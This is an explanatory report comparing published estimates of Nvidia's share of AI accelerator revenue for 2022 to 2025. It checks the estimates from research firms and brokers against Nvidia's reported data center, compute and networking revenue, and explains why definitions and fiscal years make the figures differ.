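# Analyst estimates of Nvidia's share of AI accelerator revenue, 2022 to 2025

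## What goes into a market share for AI chips

Nvidia, an American chip designer, sells more of the chips that train and run AI models than any other company. Published estimates of its market share for 2022 to 2025 range from about 65 percent to 98 percent, and both extremes come from one research firm, TechInsights, for 2023. TechInsights' *Data-Center AI Chip Market* (2024) put Nvidia at 65 percent of all data center AI chips. Another TechInsights study put it at 98 percent of data center GPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023* (2024). The two figures cover different products, so they don't contradict each other, though either could still be wrong.

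### The chips

An AI accelerator is a data center chip built or adapted to train and run AI models. During training, computers process large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output is good enough. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question put to a chatbot. Nvidia (2026) said in its annual report for fiscal 2026 that inference had overtaken training as the larger use of its customers' computing.

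The general-purpose type of accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia first sold GPUs to draw video game graphics. They also suit AI because they do many simple calculations at the same time, which is most of what running a neural network involves. AMD, another American chip company, also sells GPUs for data centers.

A custom chip, also called an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is an accelerator designed for one company's needs, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. A cloud company often pays a design partner such as Broadcom or Marvell to help develop the chip. Google, for example, in effect buys its TPUs from Broadcom. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Google designs the overall architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer, TSMC.

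Servers also contain CPUs, the ordinary processors that run most software. A CPU can run an AI model, usually more slowly than an accelerator, and some analysts count CPUs used this way as AI chips.

### The formula

A revenue share is a simple fraction:

Nvidia's share = Nvidia's revenue ÷ (Nvidia's revenue + everyone else's revenue)

Nvidia's revenue and the market total must cover the same class of products over the same period. A unit share counts chips instead of dollars, so it differs from the revenue share when Nvidia's chips cost more or less than its rivals' chips.

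Nvidia publishes its own revenue, so the numerator of its market share is fairly well known. Rivals' revenue is harder to estimate, because some report AI chips inside a larger category and others never sell the chips they make. Nvidia's share is also more sensitive to changes in rivals' revenue than in its own. If Nvidia holds 80 percent of the market, an extra dollar of rival revenue moves its share four times as far as an extra dollar of Nvidia revenue. Deciding which companies count as rivals therefore tends to matter more than measuring Nvidia's sales precisely.

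Nvidia's share depends on which chips an analyst counts. In a hypothetical year, Nvidia sells $80 billion of GPUs and other firms sell $5 billion. Cloud companies spend $15 billion on custom chips for their own use, and buyers spend $20 billion on CPUs to run AI. Nvidia's share is 94 percent if the analyst counts only GPUs, and 67 percent if the analyst also counts custom chips and CPUs.

### What Nvidia reports

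Nvidia divides its data center revenue into compute and networking. Compute is mostly GPUs and the systems around them. Networking is the switches, cables and adapters that join the chips together.

According to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026), Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named for the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2025 ran from 29 January 2024 to 26 January 2025, so it matches calendar 2024 to within a few weeks.

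| Fiscal year | Roughly calendar | Data center ($bn) | Compute ($bn) | Networking ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2022 | 15.01 | 11.32 | 3.69 |
| 2024 | 2023 | 47.53 | 38.95 | 8.58 |
| 2025 | 2024 | 115.19 | 102.20 | 12.99 |
| 2026 | 2025 | 193.74 | 162.36 | 31.38 |

The fiscal 2023 row comes from Nvidia's *Notes to the Consolidated Financial Statements* for fiscal 2025, and the other three from the fiscal 2026 annual report. (Epoch AI's methodology lists $115.3 billion and $102.3 billion for fiscal 2025, about $0.1 billion above the filing. The gap is too small to affect any share.)

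The figures in the table are the most reliable on this subject, and any estimate of Nvidia's share has to be consistent with them. If a research firm publishes both a share and a market size, multiplying the two gives the revenue it attributed to Nvidia, which can be compared with the table.

The series gets harder to extend after fiscal 2026. In May 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it would split data center revenue by type of customer instead of into compute and networking. One category covers the big public clouds and consumer internet companies, and the other covers everyone else. Nvidia still gave compute and networking figures for that quarter.

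### Five choices

An analyst's most basic decision is which chips to count. In the invented market, Nvidia has $80 billion of the $85 billion in GPU revenue, or 94 percent. Including CPUs lowers its share to 76 percent. For the real market, Jonathan Goldberg, founder of the consulting firm D2D Advisory, used a wide definition. He added up the data center revenue of Nvidia, Intel and AMD and found that Nvidia had 73 percent, at a time when it was taking in about $14 billion a quarter from data centers. Much of Intel's data center revenue comes from CPUs, including those not used for AI, so Goldberg's figure is a share of data center processor revenue and shouldn't be used as a share of AI accelerator revenue. He also warns that the three companies define their data center businesses differently, and that Intel's early figures included networking and memory.

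Nvidia's share also depends on whether analysts count the chips that companies use in-house. Google runs its own AI on TPUs and rents them to cloud customers such as Anthropic, and a rented chip has no sale price. An analyst who counts only chips sold on the open market leaves these chips out. Nvidia's annual report lists Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft as competitors because their internal teams design AI hardware, alongside companies such as AMD and Intel that sell it. Counting the $15 billion of custom chips in the invented market lowers Nvidia's share from 94 percent to 80 percent, and counting the CPUs as well lowers it to 67 percent. The $15 billion is what the cloud companies paid for the chips. An analyst could instead use an imputed price, closer to what a comparable chip would sell for.

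Shares by use or region are also hard to estimate, because the categories in company accounts don't match the ones being measured. Anyone estimating Nvidia's share of training alone has to guess, because the same GPU can do both training and inference and Nvidia doesn't report revenue from each separately. AI revenue is hard to separate from other revenue too, since data center GPUs also do scientific simulation and data analysis. Nvidia warns in its risk factors that it is hard to estimate "with any reasonable degree of precision" how AI models affect its reported revenue.

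Market share estimates also depend on how revenue is assigned to countries and whether China is included. Nvidia first reported $17.1 billion of revenue from China for fiscal 2025, based on billing addresses. A year later it reported $25.0 billion for the same year, based on where customers have their headquarters. Both figures cover the whole company, including gaming. Billing addresses can differ greatly from where products are sent: Singapore accounted for 18 percent of fiscal 2025 revenue by billing address but less than 2 percent by shipment. An estimate that excludes China has to subtract one of the two China figures, which are almost $8 billion apart. The choice to exclude China also matters more than it used to. Nvidia says that by the end of fiscal 2026, US export controls and Chinese government policy had effectively shut it out of China's data center computing market, so a worldwide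 total now includes Chinese chips bought in a market where Nvidia can barely compete.

The analyst also has to decide which revenue to count. Nvidia's data center products mostly reach customers as "rack-scale systems, subsystems, or modules", according to the *Business* chapter of its fiscal 2026 report, and one such rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* describes fiscal 2026 as the year the company moved from selling smaller server systems to full data center installations. Compute revenue is therefore somewhat larger than chip revenue. Epoch AI cites one estimate that a complete server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs sells for about 38 percent more than the GPUs alone. It thinks the overall effect on Nvidia's revenue is much smaller, because other companies, including Dell and Supermicro, seem to assemble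 most of the servers. Nvidia also counts software and cloud services as compute, and these brought in about $2 billion in 2024, out of roughly $100 billion in compute revenue.

Networking is a bigger item, and it grew by 142 percent in fiscal 2026 while compute grew by 59 percent. If Nvidia's rivals sold $40 billion of accelerators that year, a figure chosen only for the example, Nvidia's share would be 80 percent counting only its compute revenue and 83 percent counting all its data center revenue. The second calculation is unfair because it includes Nvidia's switches and cables but not its rivals'. An analyst who includes networking should also add the networking sales of Broadcom, Cisco and Arista, but the result would no longer be a share of chips.

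Nvidia has grown so fast that the choice of twelve-month period can affect its share more than the treatment of networking revenue. AMD and Intel close their books at the end of December, and their calendar 2025 results should be compared with Nvidia's fiscal 2026, when its data center revenue was $193.7 billion. Using Nvidia's fiscal 2025 because the labels match gives $115.2 billion instead. With the same hypothetical $40 billion for the rivals, that mistake lowers Nvidia's share from 83 percent to 74 percent.

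Many writers avoid confusing Nvidia's fiscal years with calendar years by naming each one after the calendar year it mostly covers. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia tops projections, hypes Blackwell launch* (2025) calls the company's $130 billion for fiscal 2025 its "2024 revenue", and Data Center Dynamics gives the fiscal 2024 total of $60.9 billion as revenue for 2023. Both labels are accurate to within a month, but a reader who sees "2024" in one article and "fiscal 2024" in another may take them for the same period, even though data center revenue more than doubled between the two.

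### Who makes the estimates

Brokers, the banks and securities firms that advise investors on stocks, estimate Nvidia's market share in order to forecast its revenue and value its stock. They multiply their forecast of world spending on AI chips by the share they expect Nvidia to hold. The revenue forecast can soon be checked against Nvidia's results. S&P Global's *Nvidia post earnings review* (2026) did this for the quarter that ended in January 2026, when Nvidia reported $68.1 billion, 2.9 percent above analysts' consensus of $66.2 billion. The market share can't be checked this way because nobody publishes an official total for the market. A broker who overestimates the share and underestimates the market can still come close on revenue.

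Research firms such as TechInsights and TrendForce sell market data to companies and investors through reports and subscriptions. The definitions behind the data are usually available only to paying customers. TechInsights' *Year in Review*, on data center chips in 2022, is typical in that the public can read a summary but only subscribers can read the full article.

A smaller group reconstructs the numbers from company accounts. Goldberg published the raw data and sources behind his chart, and Epoch AI publishes the code for its estimates of chip sales. Readers can check these reconstructions and substitute their own assumptions, which they can't do with a number from a press release. But the method is limited by what companies disclose. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI has to rely on Broadcom's remarks to investors, press reports and a model of what the chip costs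 to make.

Most people see the paid estimates as a single percentage in a news story, often without a definition of what it measures. The 98 percent from TechInsights was Nvidia's share of data center GPUs. The headline of Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023* called it "98% AI Market Dominance", which would include custom chips that the GPU count left out. Research firms can also mislabel their own numbers. A subheading in TrendForce's *Strong Cloud AI Server Demand Propels NVIDIA's FY2Q24 Data Center Business* gives Nvidia's data center business a "market share" above 76 percent, but the text below it shows that this is the portion of Nvidia's own revenue that came from data centers that quarter, a figure that doesn't include competitors' sales.

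## Estimates that count only GPUs

The narrowest definition of the market counts only GPUs sold for data centers. It excludes custom chips such as Google's TPUs, which leaves AMD and Intel as the only established chip companies competing with Nvidia. Neither sold many data center GPUs in 2022 or 2023, so estimates of Nvidia's share are high, ranging from 92 to 98 percent.

The accelerators that GPU-only estimates leave out far outnumber the GPUs made by Nvidia's rivals. For 2023, TechInsights counted 3.8 million Nvidia GPUs, 2 million Google TPUs and 500,000 accelerators from all other companies, according to CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year*. Nvidia's share of those chips is 60 percent, compared with 98 percent in TechInsights' count of GPUs alone for the same year.

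### The published figures

New Street Research, an independent equity research firm, estimated Nvidia's share of GPUs for machine learning at 95 percent in early 2023. The bank Wells Fargo estimated Nvidia's share at 98 percent for 2023, with Nvidia sales of $37.2 billion.

TechInsights estimated Nvidia's share at 98 percent, also for 2023. The trade publication HPCwire made the estimate public, and other outlets then cited HPCwire. One of the fuller accounts, Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's GPU shipment volume last year was exposed* (2024), reports that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million of the 3.85 million data center GPUs sold in 2023. Nvidia's revenue from them was $36.2 billion, or 98 percent of the total, up from $10.9 billion in 2022.

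IoT Analytics, a German market research firm, has published 92 percent twice. The first time was in December 2023, for a market of $49 billion that year, as Williams (2023), in *NVIDIA, OpenAI & Microsoft leading in generative AI market*, reported. The second was in IoT Analytics' *The leading generative AI companies* (2025), for a 2024 market of $125 billion. (Another research firm, Futurum, also had Nvidia at 92 percent of GPUs for AI in 2023, according to Clarke, in *Nvidia dominates AI processor market set to hit US$100bn in 2026*.)

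| Firm | Published | Year covered | Nvidia's share | Measure | Nvidia's sales | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Street Research | Early 2023 | Not stated | 95% | Not stated | – | – |
| Wells Fargo | Around the start of 2024 | 2023 | 98% | Revenue | $37.2bn | about $38bn |
| TechInsights | By June 2024 | 2023 | 98% | Revenue | $36.2bn | about $37bn |
| TechInsights | By June 2024 | 2023 | 98% | Units | 3.76m | 3.85m |
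| IoT Analytics | December 2023 | 2023 | 92% | Revenue | about $45bn | $49bn |
| IoT Analytics | January 2025 | 2024 | 92% | Revenue | just over $115bn | $125bn |

The amounts marked "about" follow from the share and the other amount in the row.

IoT Analytics' series stops at 2024 for now. In early December 2026, the firm was still selling the January 2025 edition of its generative AI report. It published a report on data center equipment in November 2025, but only subscribers can see the vendor shares in it.

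When shares are this close to 100 percent, small differences between them imply large relative differences in rivals' revenue. At 98 percent, rivals earn about $2 for every $100 that Nvidia earns. At 95 percent they earn a little over $5, and at 92 percent almost $9. Rivals' revenue relative to Nvidia's is therefore more than four times as high in the IoT Analytics estimate as in those from Wells Fargo and TechInsights.

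### Checking Nvidia's side

Nvidia reported $38.95 billion of compute revenue for fiscal 2024, which is roughly calendar 2023. Wells Fargo's estimate of $37.2 billion is 4 percent lower, and TechInsights' estimate of $36.2 billion is 7 percent lower. Both should be lower, since compute revenue covers more than chips. TechInsights' estimate of $10.9 billion for 2022 is also below the corresponding compute revenue of $11.32 billion. New Street's figure can't be checked this way without a market size.

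TechInsights' numbers also imply that Nvidia earned an average of about $4,100 per data center GPU in 2022 and $9,600 in 2023, which is how its revenue could more than triple while shipments grew by 42 percent. Even the higher average is well below the price of the H100, Nvidia's best-known AI chip of the time, which Morales puts at over $30,000 per card in *Nvidia shipped 3.76M data center GPUs in 2023*. The 3.76 million GPUs shipped that year must include many cheaper cards.

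Wells Fargo's forecast for 2024 was much less accurate than its estimate for 2023. Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA To Dominate AI Share In 2024* that the bank expected Nvidia to earn about $46 billion in data center revenue and hold its market share steady. Nvidia's compute revenue alone came to $102.2 billion. The bank was roughly right about the share, but its revenue forecast was less than half the actual figure, so a broker's accuracy on one is a poor guide to its accuracy on the other.

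IoT Analytics puts Nvidia's 2024 revenue from data center GPUs at "just over $115 billion," up 142 percent, which is consistent with its estimate that Nvidia had 92 percent of a $125 billion market. Those figures match Nvidia's entire data center revenue for fiscal 2025, including networking, which grew 142 percent to $115.19 billion. Compute revenue alone was $13 billion lower and grew 162 percent. IoT Analytics doesn't name the line it used, but it seems very likely that it took revenue for the whole data center segment, including switches and cables, and labeled it GPU revenue.

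The first edition shows the same pattern. According to Williams, it estimated Nvidia's data center GPU sales at $3.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2022. In fiscal 2023, Nvidia averaged $3.75 billion a quarter in total data center revenue, of which only $2.83 billion came from compute.

The definition published in *Generative AI Market Report 2025-2030* (Fernandez, 2025) includes "GPU systems such as specialized GPU server racks" and excludes CPUs, consumer GPUs and ASICs, but doesn't mention networking. Some networking equipment comes inside a rack, so part of Nvidia's networking revenue may fit the definition, but almost certainly not all of it.

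The mistake, if it is one, hardly affects Nvidia's share. Removing Nvidia's networking revenue and leaving its rivals' $10 billion unchanged lowers the share from 92 percent to 91 percent, but reduces the market size from $125 billion to about $112 billion. The $125 billion figure is therefore unsuitable as a total for GPU spending in 2024.

### Checking the rivals' side

Press accounts of the TechInsights study are inconsistent. Wallstreetcn reported that AMD shipped about 500,000 data center GPUs in 2023 and Intel 400,000, or 900,000 between them. But subtracting Nvidia's 3.76 million from the total of 3.85 million leaves only 90,000 for all other vendors.

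The larger number, 900,000 rival GPUs, is inconsistent with the rest of the study. It would make Nvidia's unit share 81 percent instead of 98. A 98 percent revenue share would leave about $740 million for AMD and Intel, or roughly $800 per chip, which is implausibly low for a data center GPU when Nvidia was averaging $9,600. The number also conflicts with CRN's account of TechInsights' research, in which all accelerator makers other than Nvidia and Google, including Amazon, shipped 500,000 chips in total.

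The most likely explanation is an extra zero. If AMD shipped 50,000 and Intel 40,000, the total is 90,000, exactly the difference between 3.76 million and 3.85 million, and the average price is about $8,200, close to Nvidia's. Wallstreetcn also describes Intel as filling "the remaining gap", which suggests that the two numbers should account for the whole difference. Only TechInsights' own breakdown could confirm this. Until then, the separate figures for AMD and Intel aren't usable, though the 3.76 million and 3.85 million are.

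It is also unclear which Intel products belong in the count. Intel sold the Ponte Vecchio and Flex data center GPUs, but by 2024 it was concentrating on Gaudi, an AI chip that Wallstreetcn describes as less flexible than a GPU. A strict GPU count would exclude Gaudi. Because the total includes so few rival chips, the choice to count Gaudi or not could noticeably change Intel's figure, but it would barely change Nvidia's.

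IoT Analytics estimates that AMD had 4 percent of the market in 2024, or $5 billion. That is consistent with the figure from AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, who told investors in February 2025 that the company's data center AI business had brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

AMD's sales in 2023 are less certain. IoT Analytics estimates that AMD's data center GPU revenue grew 179 percent in 2024, which implies about $1.8 billion in 2023. That is more than twice the combined revenue that TechInsights' figures imply for AMD and Intel. Su said in April 2024 that AMD's newest GPU line, the MI300, had reached $1 billion in sales in less than two quarters. Some of those sales came in 2024, so older products would have had to supply at least $800 million of the $1.8 billion. IoT Analytics may well have overestimated AMD's 2023 revenue. If it didn't, Nvidia's share of GPU revenue that year was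 between 95 and 96 percent, and the two estimates of 98 percent are slightly too high.

IoT Analytics also counts some companies that don't make GPUs. It says its market excludes TPUs, ASICs and other chips, yet it gives a 2 percent share to the Chinese company Huawei, whose Ascend AI chips use Huawei's own architecture. The GPU chapter of the full report also profiles Cerebras and Groq, two American startups with specialized AI chips. Like Nvidia and AMD, these companies sell to outside customers. Fernandez's definition counts only external spending and leaves out what Google and Amazon spend on developing their own chips. So IoT Analytics seems to measure something closer to all AI accelerators on the open market than to GPUs alone.

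This explains much of the gap between 92 and 98 percent. In 2024, Nvidia had $102.2 billion in compute revenue and AMD had a little over $5 billion in AI revenue, so Nvidia's share of the two companies' total was about 95 percent. Intel expected just over $500 million from its accelerators in the second half of 2024, and including that amount still leaves Nvidia's share at about 95 percent.

Nvidia's share of GPU revenue therefore probably slipped from between 95 and 98 percent in 2023 to about 95 percent in 2024. AMD's sales were growing faster than it had predicted, and Su raised her 2024 forecast from $3.5 billion in January of that year to more than $4 billion in April. But Nvidia was growing almost as fast from a far larger base, so AMD gained very little market share.

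### Graphics cards for PCs

Jon Peddie Research estimated Nvidia's share of the PC graphics card market at 88 percent for the first quarter of 2024 and 94 percent for the second quarter of 2025. Investor articles cite these figures as evidence of Nvidia's position in AI chips, but they don't measure that market.

The firm counts shipments of "add-in boards", graphics cards that plug into a PC, regardless of price. Companies shipped 11.6 million of them in the second quarter of 2025 (Peddie, 2025, *Q2'25 PC graphics add-in board shipments increased 27.0% from last quarter*). That is about three times the number of data center GPUs TechInsights counted for all of 2023. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's share of the quarter's shipments at 94 percent and AMD's at 6 percent, with Intel's too small to register.

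Graphics card shares are easily confused with data center shares because Nvidia and AMD lead both markets and the figures fall in the same range. Headlines also drop the word "card". Club386's *Nvidia continues crushing competition, claiming 94% of discrete GPU market*, on the fourth quarter of 2025, uses a term that covers any GPU separate from the CPU, including data center GPUs. Peddie's announcements also mention data center boards, but give only their growth, which was 4.7 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 17 percent in the fourth. Morales avoids the problem by presenting the 88 percent for desktop GPUs and TechInsights' 98 percent for data center GPUs together, as shares of separate markets.

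The gaming and AI chip markets don't have to move together. They compete for some of the same parts, and a forecast quoted on Slashdot in June 2024 was for flat or low shipments of gaming cards in the next quarter and another rise in GPUs for AI training. Market shares can diverge too. Nvidia gained 10 percentage points of the graphics card market between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, according to Club386. That gain shows only that PC buyers were choosing fewer AMD cards, and it isn't evidence that Nvidia pulled far ahead of AMD in AI chips during 2025.

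Jon Peddie Research has published one market-share estimate for AI chips. Shortly after Nvidia reported results for the quarter that ended in July 2025, Peddie wrote in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* that one of the 108 companies offering AI processors holds 95 percent of the hardware market. Peddie doesn't name the company in that sentence, but adds that no other developer of AI processors seems close to Nvidia in volume or revenue.

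The 95 percent share also covers markets outside data centers. The firm divides AI processors into five segments, and only two of them, hyperscale training and cloud infrastructure, are data center markets. The others are cars, "edge" devices that run AI outside a data center, and small connected gadgets (the internet of things). Peddie doesn't say whether the 95 percent refers to revenue or units. Revenue seems more likely, since he expects shipments of edge and internet-of-things chips to far exceed those for data centers, and Nvidia is very unlikely to make 95 percent of all AI chips shipped.

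If Peddie's figure is a revenue share, it leaves very little for chips that companies make for themselves. Applied to Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2025, it implies combined revenue of $5.4 billion for the other 107 companies, and AMD alone had more than $5 billion. The remainder is too small to include Google's TPUs at near market prices, so the figure probably excludes them or counts them at a very low value. The firm sells a quarterly report on AI processors but has not publicly released a share for data center AI chips alone.

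## Estimates that count custom chips and CPUs too

Most published figures for Nvidia's share of "AI chips" count custom chips as well as GPUs, and some also count the CPUs that run AI models. Nvidia's share is therefore lower than it would be for GPUs alone. Published worldwide figures for these wider markets range from 65 to 95 percent.

In its estimates for 2023, the research firm Futurum divided AI chips in data centers into four classes: GPUs, CPUs, dedicated accelerators that any company can buy (such as Intel's Gaudi), and the custom chips of public cloud companies. Nvidia had 92 percent of GPU revenue. According to Clarke, it also had 37 percent of CPU revenue and 75 percent of revenue from all four classes combined.

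| Chips counted, 2023 | Market ($bn) | Nvidia ($bn) | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 27.7 | 25.5 | 92% |
| GPUs, dedicated accelerators and custom chips | 30.0 | 25.5 | 85% |
| All of these plus CPUs used for AI | 37.7 | 28.3 | 75% |

Futurum didn't publish the 85 percent figure, but it follows from the other numbers. Adding CPUs lowers Nvidia's share more than adding custom chips does, partly because Futurum counted so few custom chips. It put them at $1.3 billion and attributed 58 percent of that, or about $750 million, to Google. That comes to less than $400 for each of the 2 million TPUs TechInsights counted for the same year. Futurum covered only chips available for public use and left out those that Meta, Tesla and Apple designed for themselves. It probably also left out most of the TPUs Google kept for its own work.

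### Which CPUs to count

Omdia, another research firm, at first excluded CPUs such as Intel's Xeon, then very common in servers. It counted "only those chips that integrate distinct subsystems dedicated to AI processing". On that definition, Nvidia had 80.6 percent of the market in 2020, or $3.2 billion of $4 billion, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia has absolutely trounced AMD in this vital chip area*. Google came third with its TPUs and Intel fourth.

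Omdia analyst Jonathan Cassell said Intel would have ranked first if Omdia had counted CPUs, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia has 80% share of AI processors, Omdia says, except…*. However, it is hard to work out how much CPU revenue comes from AI. Another analyst, Jack Gold, estimated that Intel earned at least $2.8 billion from data center Xeons in one quarter of 2021, but an unknown part of that came from chips running ordinary software, so anyone who counts CPUs "used for AI" has to guess the fraction.

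By August 2025, Omdia's forecasts included CPUs with built-in AI hardware. Omdia may have been applying the old rule to newer CPUs, but including them makes the 2020 share a poor starting point for a trend.

TechInsights' estimate of 65 percent almost certainly includes CPUs. It put Intel second with 22 percent and AMD third with 11. Bank of America expected Intel to have less than 1 percent of the AI chip market in 2024, according to Newsio's *Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, but there’s more competition than ever*, a repost of a CNBC article. Intel's accelerator business was far too small to explain 22 percent, so most of that share must be Xeon CPUs. TechInsights also left less than 3 percent for all other companies, so it gave Google's TPUs a very small share or left them out.

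Futurum's CPU numbers also look odd, because a 37 percent share gives Nvidia about $2.8 billion of CPU revenue in 2023, more than Intel. Nvidia makes a CPU called Grace, but in August 2023 it had only just started promoting the product that combines Grace with a GPU, according to Jordan News' *How Nvidia built a competitive moat around AI chips*, a reprint from the *New York Times*. If that $2.8 billion belonged to Intel and AMD, Nvidia's share of Futurum's market would be 68 percent instead of 75.

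### Checking the totals against Nvidia's accounts

TechInsights described its 65 percent figure as Nvidia's share of the 2023 market, which it valued at $17.7 billion. That share would be $11.5 billion, less than a third of Nvidia's compute revenue for the year. The amount also conflicts with TechInsights' own estimate of $36.2 billion for Nvidia's data center GPUs in 2023.

The figure most likely describes 2022, when Nvidia's compute revenue was $11.3 billion. TechInsights' later data support this. Its *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q2 2025* (2025) put the market for accelerators and AI CPUs at $142 billion in 2024, 2.6 times its size in 2023, which was in turn 2.5 times its size in 2022. That implies about $55 billion for 2023 and $22 billion for 2022. The $17.7 billion would also fit a single quarter late in 2023. TechInsights hasn't confirmed either inference, but the 65 percent shouldn't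 be used as Nvidia's share for all of 2023.

Futurum's 2023 total has a milder version of the same problem. Its figure for the entire market, $37.7 billion, is less than Nvidia's compute revenue of $38.95 billion. Futurum's figure for Nvidia should be slightly below compute revenue, but it is 27 percent below, while the Wells Fargo and TechInsights estimates were within 7 percent of it. Using Nvidia's full compute revenue and keeping Futurum's $9.4 billion for rivals raises Nvidia's share from 75 percent to 81 percent.

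Futurum's *4Q 2024* (2025) gave Nvidia 85 percent and AMD 6 percent of a $32.6 billion market in the fourth quarter of 2024. The same press release lists Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter as $35.6 billion, again more than the whole market. That revenue includes networking, which averaged about $3.2 billion a quarter that year, so Nvidia's compute revenue was probably around $32 billion, compared with the $27.7 billion that Futurum's share implies. Correcting both Nvidia's revenue and the market total makes little difference this time, raising Nvidia's share only to 87 percent.

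Nvidia's rise from 75 to 85 percent in Futurum's data doesn't mean that it widened its lead over AMD. Nvidia sells nearly all the GPUs, and GPUs grew from 74 percent of the market in 2023 to 88 percent in the last quarter of 2024, mostly at the expense of CPUs. Futurum's categories are also slightly inconsistent. The 2025 release calls AMD's MI300X a custom accelerator, but Futurum's *AI Processors and Accelerators Used in Data Center Market for AI Applications* lists AMD's Instinct line, which includes the MI300X, under GPUs.

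Some firms have published a market total but no share for Nvidia, and dividing Nvidia's compute revenue by that total gives a rough share. Dell'Oro, a research firm that covers data center equipment, estimated that accelerator revenue grew 224 percent in 2023 to roughly $45 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Hyperscalers are a bigger threat to Nvidia’s market share than AMD, Intel*. That total includes the big cloud companies' custom chips. The growth rate implies about $14 billion for 2022.

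Omdia estimated the market at $123 billion in 2024 and expected $207 billion in 2025. TechInsights expected $220 billion for 2025 and repeated that forecast in *Narrative* (2026).

| Market total from | Year | Market ($bn) | CPUs counted | Nvidia's compute revenue ÷ market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Oro | 2022 | about 14 | No | 81% |
| Dell'Oro | 2023 | about 45 | No | 87% |
| TechInsights | 2023 | about 55 | AI CPUs | 71% |
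| Omdia | 2024 | 123 | Possibly those with AI hardware | 83% |
| TechInsights | 2024 | 142 | AI CPUs | 72% |
| Omdia | 2025 | 207 (forecast) | Possibly those with AI hardware | 78% |
| TechInsights | 2025 | 220 (forecast) | AI CPUs | 74% |

These shares are probably a few points too high, because Nvidia's compute revenue covers more than chips, while the totals may cover only chips. Using TechInsights' figure of $36.2 billion for Nvidia's GPUs instead lowers the Dell'Oro share for 2023 from 87 percent to 80 percent. The year-to-year changes are also uncertain. Between 2024 and 2025, Nvidia's share falls five points with Omdia's totals but rises two with TechInsights', and both firms forecast their 2025 totals before the year's results were complete.

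A separate TechInsights series suggests that custom chips did gain share in 2025. It covers all data center processors, including CPUs not used for AI. TechInsights' *Tracker* reports that GPUs made up 66 percent of that market in 2024 and custom chips 15 percent. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2025) reports 61 and 23 percent for the second quarter of 2025. Without the CPUs, GPUs fell from about 81 percent of accelerator revenue to 73 percent, and Nvidia's share can't be higher than the share of all GPUs. Part of the drop came from delayed and possibly canceled GPU shipments to China, so a single quarter may exaggerate the decline.

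TechInsights' series for all data center processors totals $136.3 billion in 2024, less than the $142 billion in its series for AI chips alone. The AI series covers "accelerator cards", so it may include the price of boards and memory that the other series leaves out.

Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, put revenue from AI processors at more than $200 billion in 2025. It credits Nvidia with a little over $125 billion of chip revenue from all its businesses, according to Channel Dive, so Nvidia has less than 63 percent of AI processor revenue by Gartner's accounting. Nvidia itself reported much more, $193.7 billion from data centers alone, for almost the same twelve months. Gartner may be leaving out the value of systems and networking equipment, and its AI processors may include some for PCs and phones. Dividing Nvidia's reported compute revenue by $200 billion gives 81 percent,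 but this mixes two ways of counting.

### What the brokers published

Morgan Stanley's estimate for 2024 is the easiest to check because the bank gave revenue by company. Saleem, in *Morgan Stanley Research*, reports $98 billion for Nvidia, $5 billion for AMD, $8 billion for Broadcom and about $2 billion for Marvell and Alchip, two smaller design partners. Nvidia's share of the total is 87 percent. Elsewhere in the note, the bank gives $12 billion for all custom chips, which fits better with its estimate that they made up 10 percent of the market. Using the $12 billion figure, Nvidia's share is 85 percent.

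The $98 billion estimate is 4 percent below Nvidia's compute revenue, as expected, because it covers only chips. The estimate for custom chips is less certain because Morgan Stanley counted what the design partners earned rather than what the finished chips might have sold for.

Bank of America has published shares for two markets. Boughedda (2024) reported that, for the fourth quarter of 2023, the bank gave Nvidia nearly 95 percent of GPU units and more than 97 percent "at a system level" because Nvidia's prices were higher. These GPU-only figures are in line with the others for that year.

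In November 2025, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya put Nvidia's share at 85 percent and predicted a decline to 75 percent by 2030, according to Cailian Press' *Bank of America backs NVIDIA* (2025). Arya valued the "AI data center market" at $242 billion, which implies $206 billion for Nvidia. Nvidia's data center revenue for fiscal 2026 was $193.7 billion, of which $162.4 billion came from compute and the rest from networking. His market figure therefore almost certainly includes networking, and perhaps some revenue that he expected in 2026, so the 85 percent isn't a share of chip revenue alone.

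In July 2023, analysts at Mizuho, a Japanese bank, wrote that Nvidia's share was more than 90 percent "today" and would be about 75 percent in 2027, a forecast they called conservative. In June 2024, Newsio's repost gave Mizuho's estimate of Nvidia's share as between 70 and 95 percent of the chips that train and deploy AI models. In February 2025, Mizuho forecast that Nvidia would have 74 percent in 2027, custom chips 21 percent and AMD 4 percent, according to Zafar's *NVIDIA Can Earn $259 Billion In AI Revenue By 2027, Believes Analyst*.

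Mizuho's two forecasts for 2027 give Nvidia almost the same share of markets of different sizes. The first put Nvidia's revenue at about $300 billion in a market of more than $400 billion, and the later one put it at $259 billion in a market of $350 billion. Mizuho's 21 percent share for custom chips comes to about $74 billion in 2027, while Morgan Stanley expected $30 billion.

Mizuho's estimate of 70 to 95 percent for 2024 is too wide to test. Rivals' revenue relative to Nvidia's is about eight times as high at 70 percent as at 95 percent. The CNBC article doesn't give Mizuho's method, the period covered or the chips counted. The range could reflect uncertainty about what custom chips are worth. It could also cover two markets, with a high share in training and a lower one in inference.

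### Training and inference

In August 2023, Jordan News' reprint cited Omdia as saying that Nvidia had more than 70 percent of AI chip sales and an even larger share in training generative AI models. Omdia gave no number for the training share.

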